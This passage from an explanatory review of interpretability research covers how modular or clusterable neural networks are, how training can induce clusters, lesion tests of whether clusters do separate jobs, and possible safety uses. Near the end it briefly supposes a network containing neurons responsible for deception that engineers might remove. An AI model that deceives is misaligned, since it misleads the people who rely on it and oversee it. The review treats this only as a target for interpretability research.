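Every network given a clusterable initialization was more clusterable than all shuffled versions of itself, and test accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of that of normally initialized networks. On pruned MNIST networks, the share of weight crossing cluster boundaries fell from about 74% to 48%. Pruning probably helps so much here because it removes the smallest weights, and the initialization makes most weights between neurons with different tags small.

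However, the tags are arbitrary because the team assigns them before the network has seen any data. A low n-cut at the end therefore shows mainly that training did not undo the initial arrangement. The network may put related computations in the same cluster because communication is easier there, but the method does not require it.

The initialization did little for CNNs. Before pruning, small CNNs were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, but only by about 0.1, and none were after pruning. VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 were never more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. The comparison with MLPs is not quite fair, because the team used a milder β of 0.8 for CNNs, which puts only 28% of the weight within tags.

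### Penalizing long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their inspiration from the brain, where a long connection costs energy and space. In an ordinary artificial network, neurons have no location, so nothing encourages those that work together to form a compact group. Brain-inspired modular training assigns every neuron a position and minimizes

prediction loss + λ × (sum over connections of length × |weight|)

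with a similar term for the biases. If sideways distance does not count, this reduces to an ordinary L1 penalty. At intervals, the method also swaps neurons within a layer when that shortens the connections, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

On small problems, the resulting networks are sparse enough to understand from a diagram. One network had to compute two formulas that used different pairs of inputs, and it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. Another learned to add numbers modulo 59 (where counting returns to 0 after 58) and formed three parallel parts. Removing any one part cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the three to voters who correct one another's errors. Parts that look separate can therefore contribute to the same computation, so studying one alone would not explain the network's answers.

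The method lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three formula-fitting tasks, the loss rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though from very low levels. Liu and colleagues judged the gain in interpretability by eye and tested the method only on what they call toy problems. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* later extended the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions from rewards.

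### Penalizing connections between clusters

Another approach is to fix the clusters in advance and penalize the connections between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, measured the share of a layer's weight that lies inside clusters. Dividing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters gave a share of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They then trained an MLP on MNIST and a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with a loss term that rewards a high share. With four clusters, the share reached 0.99, and the networks performed about as well as without the term.

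To measure interpretability, they used automated pruning to find the circuit for each class, meaning the part of the network needed to recognize that class. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. On MNIST, the difference averaged about 38% and ranged from 8% to 68% across the ten digits. They also reported that clusters specialized. Some could recognize a class with all other clusters switched off, and switching off a single cluster could ruin accuracy on particular classes.

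A control experiment contradicted the claim about specialization. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on CIFAR-10 networks trained without the penalty and found that their clusters specialized too. The finding of smaller circuits still held. The researchers count only 1,024 connections between clusters in a CNN with 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections cannot alone explain the reduction in circuit size.

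The 2025 paper also applies the method to language models. The training loss is the prediction loss minus λC, where C is the sum of squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. A modular version of GPT-2 with only one of its four clusters active in a middle layer failed on 80% of test samples, considerably more than an ordinary version did. Gemma, a small model from Google, performed worse on chemistry questions after modular training, and its clusters did not specialize in particular kinds of problem.

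The method cuts each layer into equal blocks, so these clusters are as arbitrary as the tags in the 2021 initialization. Starting from clusters found by a spectral algorithm gave no lasting advantage. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may use the wrong level of detail, and propose detecting sub-tasks automatically instead of specifying them beforehand.

### Removing most connections

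Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a more drastic approach that does not involve clusters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, keeping fewer as training proceeded. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

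They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other component frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

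The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The circuit would probably score badly as a cluster, because most of its components' connections serve other purposes. But the connections are few enough to inspect one by one.

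Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to choose the wrong closing brackets. Very long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

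The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and explaining each one took a researcher about a day. They do not expect to train leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

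*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

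Sparsity may also encourage different parts of a network to take on different functions. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained MLPs and a small transformer on several tasks at once, with penalties that favor sparse networks. They found compact groups of neurons for particular tasks. Keeping only one group preserved performance on its task but impaired it on the others. Specialization developed mainly in the deeper layers, while the earlier layers still served all the tasks. Training on several tasks may matter, since the MLPs trained with an L1 penalty in 2021 were usually more clusterable than their shuffled versions on the polynomial task but never on MNIST.

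Other researchers build the separation into the architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. *RouterInterp* (2026) studies such models partly because modularity has been hard to find in ordinary networks, where nobody knows what form it would take. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) instead makes groups of neurons compete during training. It reports that specialists emerge whether training is sparse or dense, but only sparse training produces modules that can work without one another.

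## Whether clusters do separate jobs, and what that offers interpretability

A low n-cut does not show that clusters do separate jobs, and Filan concedes that it is unclear why they matter if they don't. One way to test whether they do is to lesion a cluster, which means disabling its neurons, and measure the performance the network loses. Neuroscientists learn about brain regions in a similar way.

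### Lesions in a single network

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports the team's first lesion tests, on one MLP trained on Fashion-MNIST with pruning and dropout. The team divided the network into 10 clusters, then split each cluster by layer into sub-modules, because whole clusters are so large that losing any of them would do serious damage, and because early layers represent different things from later ones. The team lesioned a sub-module by setting all the weights leading into its neurons to zero.

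A sub-module counted as important if it passed three tests. Lesioning it had to reduce accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than lesioning any of 100 random groups of the same size in the same layer. It also had to contain at least 5% of its layer's neurons. Some sub-modules passed all three tests. Many were too small, and lesioning many others did more damage than lesioning random groups but not enough to matter in practice.

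The team then lesioned important sub-modules in pairs to work out which ones pass information to which. Let X be in an earlier layer than Y, and let ℓ be the accuracy lost. The extra damage from losing Y once X is already gone is

δ(Y, X) = ℓ(X and Y) − ℓ(X)

Y is important given X if losing Y once X is gone adds more than one percentage point of damage, and if losing X and Y together does more damage than losing X together with any of 50 random groups the size of Y. Suppose losing X does 10 points of damage, losing Y does 8, and losing both does 10.5. Y matters by itself, but losing it adds only half a point once X is gone. The team conjectured that in such a case all the useful information reaching Y comes from X. If instead X stops mattering once Y is gone, they inferred that X sends all its information to Y. In both cases they drew an arrow from X to Y. Several arrows in the resulting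 diagram joined pieces of the same cluster, as one would expect if clusters are internally connected.

This inference is fragile because a network that guesses among ten classes is still right about 10% of the time. A severe first lesion therefore leaves less accuracy for the second to destroy, whether or not the two groups communicate. The method also cannot identify what information passes along an arrow. The team wrote that the paper "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'". They worried that people might overestimate limited transparency and feel falsely assured that a system was safe.

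### Measuring importance and coherence

A year later, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of networks. The paper calls a network locally specialized to the extent that particular groups of neurons carry out comprehensible sub-tasks. Having a person judge every group would take too long, so the researchers looked for proxies that a computer can measure.

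Hod and colleagues started from an idealized modular network, in which every sub-task is necessary, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one. Removing a group from this idealized network would reduce the network's accuracy, and they call a group with this property important. The neurons in a group would also tend to respond to the same input features, which makes the group coherent.

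As in 2020, they split each cluster by layer. They used 16 clusters for small and mid-sized networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using four measurements:

- **Importance** is the drop in test accuracy when the piece is lesioned.
- **Visual coherence** is how strongly a single image can drive the whole piece. An optimizer adjusts the pixels to make the total response as large as possible. The total ignores signs, so strongly negative responses count too.
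- **Class coherence** is how unevenly a lesion affects the classes, measured as the largest drop in accuracy for any class minus the smallest.
- **Output entropy**, a second test of class coherence, is how undecided the network is about the class of the optimized image. Low entropy suggests that the piece favors particular classes.

Two statistics summarize each comparison. The first, the Fisher statistic, uses ranks. A piece that ranks ahead of all 19 random groups gets a percentile p of 0.025, and one that ranks behind them all gets 0.975. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over all the pieces in the network, and its expected value by chance is 0.98. A piece in first place contributes 3.69 and a piece in last place 0.03, so outstanding pieces raise the average much more than poor ones lower it. If half the pieces came first and half came last, the statistic would be 1.86, well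 above chance.

The second, the effect measure, describes the typical piece. If x is the measurement for a piece and µ is the average for its random groups, the effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + µ) over all pieces. It ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference from the random groups. A piece that does ten times as much damage as a random group scores 1.82, and one that does no damage scores 0, so a few pieces that do great damage cannot offset many that do none.

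### Mixed results

The table gives the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network, which is the method closest to the n-cut experiments. Each cell shows the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure. Figures for the first three networks combine five training runs.

| Network | Importance | Visual coherence | Class coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 1.32 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
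| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 2.12 / 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 1.72 / 1.04 | 0.49 / 0.79 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | 1.91 / 1.06 | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | – | 1.13 / 0.96 |

VGG-16 gives the clearest evidence that clusters matter. Its Fisher statistic for importance is 2.54, and its effect measure is 1.205, the value expected if every piece did about 50% more damage than a random group. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, unusually many pieces were more important than random groups (Fisher statistic 1.50), but the effect measure of 0.68 corresponds to only about half the damage of a random group. The pattern was the same when that network was divided into 8 or 12 clusters.

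Hod and colleagues count the CIFAR-10 result as a success because the method found some specialized groups, even though most of the groups were not specialized. That is reasonable if the aim is to pick out groups worth studying, but the result does not support Filan's broader conclusion that local specialization "matches the cluster structure of the network weights".

The evidence for visual coherence is more consistent, with every Fisher statistic in that column above chance, but it is weaker because the effects are small. VGG-16's 1.04 means one image could drive a typical piece about 9% more strongly than a random group. In the MLP and the small CNN there was almost no difference, and in the CIFAR-10 VGG the typical piece scored lower than a random group.

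Clusters mostly did not specialize in particular classes. By the effect measure, lesioning a cluster affected the classes more evenly than lesioning a random group in every network tested. In VGG-16, lesioning a typical cluster reduced accuracy more than lesioning a random group, but spread the loss more evenly across classes. The CIFAR-10 VGG is a partial exception, because its Fisher statistic of 2.12 indicates that some clusters were unusually class-specific, although the typical cluster was not. The entropy test also showed almost no class coherence. If the clusters have jobs, those jobs may be useful for many classes, as detecting a texture would be. Filan sees some tension between this result and the view that neurons detect features people would recognize, since some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others.

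These tests need random groups as a control. A later control experiment by Golechha and colleagues suggests that almost any large group of neurons will matter more to some classes than to others, so an uneven loss is evidence of specialization only if it exceeds the loss from a random group.

The results also suggest that clusters may do more distinct work in more clusterable networks. The typical piece mattered more than a random group only in the MNIST MLP and VGG-16. Those kinds of network were also clearly more clusterable than their shuffled copies in the 2021 n-cut experiments, while the other three mostly were not, or were only slightly more so. However, five networks are too few to establish the pattern, and Hod and colleagues did not test for it.

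### Redundant neurons

Some of these results might arise simply because the clusters contain near-copies of the same neuron. The copies would have similar weights, so the algorithm would probably group them. One image could strongly activate them all, and removing them all might do more damage than removing a random group. The cluster would then look coherent and important even if it performed no sub-task larger than a single neuron's.

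Filan gives two reasons to think that redundancy is not the full explanation. The first comes from building the graph another way, with the squared correlation between two neurons' responses across many images as the strength of the edge between them. Clusters based on these correlations should pick up copies more readily than clusters based on weights, but they were not reliably more important or coherent. The exception was the CIFAR-10 VGG, where they were much more visually coherent, with effect measures of 1.33 to 1.38 against 0.87 to 1.01 for the weight-based clusters. The team trained that network with dropout, which encourages redundancy, so copies could still explain its result.

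The second reason is that VGGs trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies, often had more important and more coherent clusters. But the numbers behind this claim are identical for these networks in the dissertation's tables of lesion and visualization results, which measure different things. At least one set must be wrong, so this argument is weaker than the first.

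### Grouping neurons by what they do

Hod and colleagues expected clusters based on responses to be better than clusters based on weights, but overall they found no clear difference. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to analyze a network without its data, though it does not settle what a functional group of neurons is.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) shows that which neurons cluster together depends on whether one measures their "upstream" or "downstream" similarity. Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond alike when the input changes, and downstream if changing their activity has similar effects on the output. Lange and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity in networks trained on classification tasks and used each to group the neurons in each hidden layer. Different upstream measures usually produced similar groups, and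 so did different downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones.

A network therefore has at least two sets of functional groups, so there is no single set for clusters in the weights to match. Hod and colleagues tested clusters for both an upstream property, visual coherence, and a downstream one, importance, so there was little reason to expect the same clusters to do well on both. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased modularity by their measure, a network-science score based on neurons' activity and effects. The 2021 n-cut experiments had found an effect in the same direction in MLPs using only the weights, so the effect does not seem to depend on one way of defining a group.

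### Whether neurons are the right unit

All these methods put each neuron in exactly one group, which is a problem if a neuron has more than one job. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Stephen Casper, a co-author of both 2021 papers, gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. If recognizing cats and recognizing cars belong to different modules, any division of whole neurons will misplace this neuron for at least one of its jobs. The network could then be modular without its neurons forming clear clusters, as the results of Saha and colleagues suggest.

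In 2024 Filan accepted that neurons may be the wrong vertices for the graph and suggested using learned features instead. One option is non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a layer's activity as a sum of recurring patterns. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features appear easier to interpret than neurons. The proposal leaves open how to measure the strength of the edges between features, since a network's weights connect neurons.

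Filan also has doubts about features. Another chapter of the dissertation examines networks trained to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. Filan found no layer from which to recover an accurate linear representation of the distance between the character and the coin. The networks also failed to predict a reward when edited frames showed the character jumping up to the coin instead of coming down on it, and they predicted high rewards for random pixels. If networks do not accurately represent even an obviously relevant quantity like the distance to the coin, a graph of learned features may be no easier to read than a graph of neurons.

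Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, raise a further difficulty. How much information their attention layers move between two positions in a text depends on the text. Filan writes that it is not obvious how to turn such a layer into a weighted graph, or how to represent a computation that spans many words without including a separate copy of the same layers for each word. Later studies have avoided parts of the problem. Zhang left attention out, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* treated each attention head as one vertex. Filan also suggests abandoning graphs for transformers. Researchers have built a programming language that compiles into transformers, and it might be possible to decompile a trained transformer into a program.

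Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from 2025, looks for structure in the weights, as the clusterability papers do. But it divides the weights into components that add up to the original network instead of assigning neurons to groups. One neuron, or even one weight, can therefore contribute to several mechanisms, which removes the difficulty with the neuron for cats and cars. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, described its origins in AXRP's episode *41* (2025), part of a podcast on AI alignment that Filan hosts. His group had run into conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders, so they decided to break up the network's parameters instead of its activations. Unlike weight-based clustering, which needs no data, the method has to run the network on data to learn which components matter for which inputs.

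Parameter decomposition may also help with attention. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention layers and other methods elsewhere, rather than one tool for everything.

### What clusters could be used for

If clusters match jobs, they could be useful for safety even if nobody understands them in detail. For example, an engineer who located the neurons responsible for deception could set their weights to zero, then retrain the network to recover any useful abilities it lost. Finding where a network performs a function may be much easier than working out exactly what it is computing. Neuroscientists have tied language and memory to particular brain regions without fully explaining how either works.

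The lesion results so far give little support for removing an unwanted ability by deleting a cluster. That would require a cluster whose removal damages one ability and spares the rest, but in VGG-16, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly than removing random neurons did. Retraining might also rebuild the unwanted ability elsewhere in the network.

Hod and colleagues propose a more modest use for their tests, which is to screen a network for groups that deserve closer study. They acknowledge that the tests don't identify a group's sub-task or how the group relates to others. Importance and coherence may not even reliably indicate that a group does a job people can understand. Somebody still has to work out what each selected group does. Filan suggests better automated measures, explanations written by language models, or examining clusters by hand.

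Filan and Casper discussed a similar idea on AXRP. Casper divided explaining a network into two steps, proposing a hypothesis about its computation and testing that hypothesis, and considered the first much harder, comparable to translating between programming languages. Filan answered that programmers already have tools, such as type checkers, that report useful facts about code without fully explaining it. Casper liked the idea of an equivalent for neural networks that would flag parts worth examining, but could not think of a particularly good example that works from a trained network's weights. Casper had co-authored a paper that proposed clustering for much the same purpose, so this answer suggests that the paper's own authors had not adopted the method as a tool.

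In the same conversation, Casper argued that AI safety researchers give too little attention to networks designed to be interpretable from the start, perhaps with sparse connections and built-in modules. Filan raised the usual objection that neural networks perform so well because they begin with little structure and can develop their own during training, which imposed structure could hinder. Casper agreed that such methods usually reduce performance, but he expected some to offer much more interpretability than others for the same loss in performance, and thought researchers had barely tried combining them.
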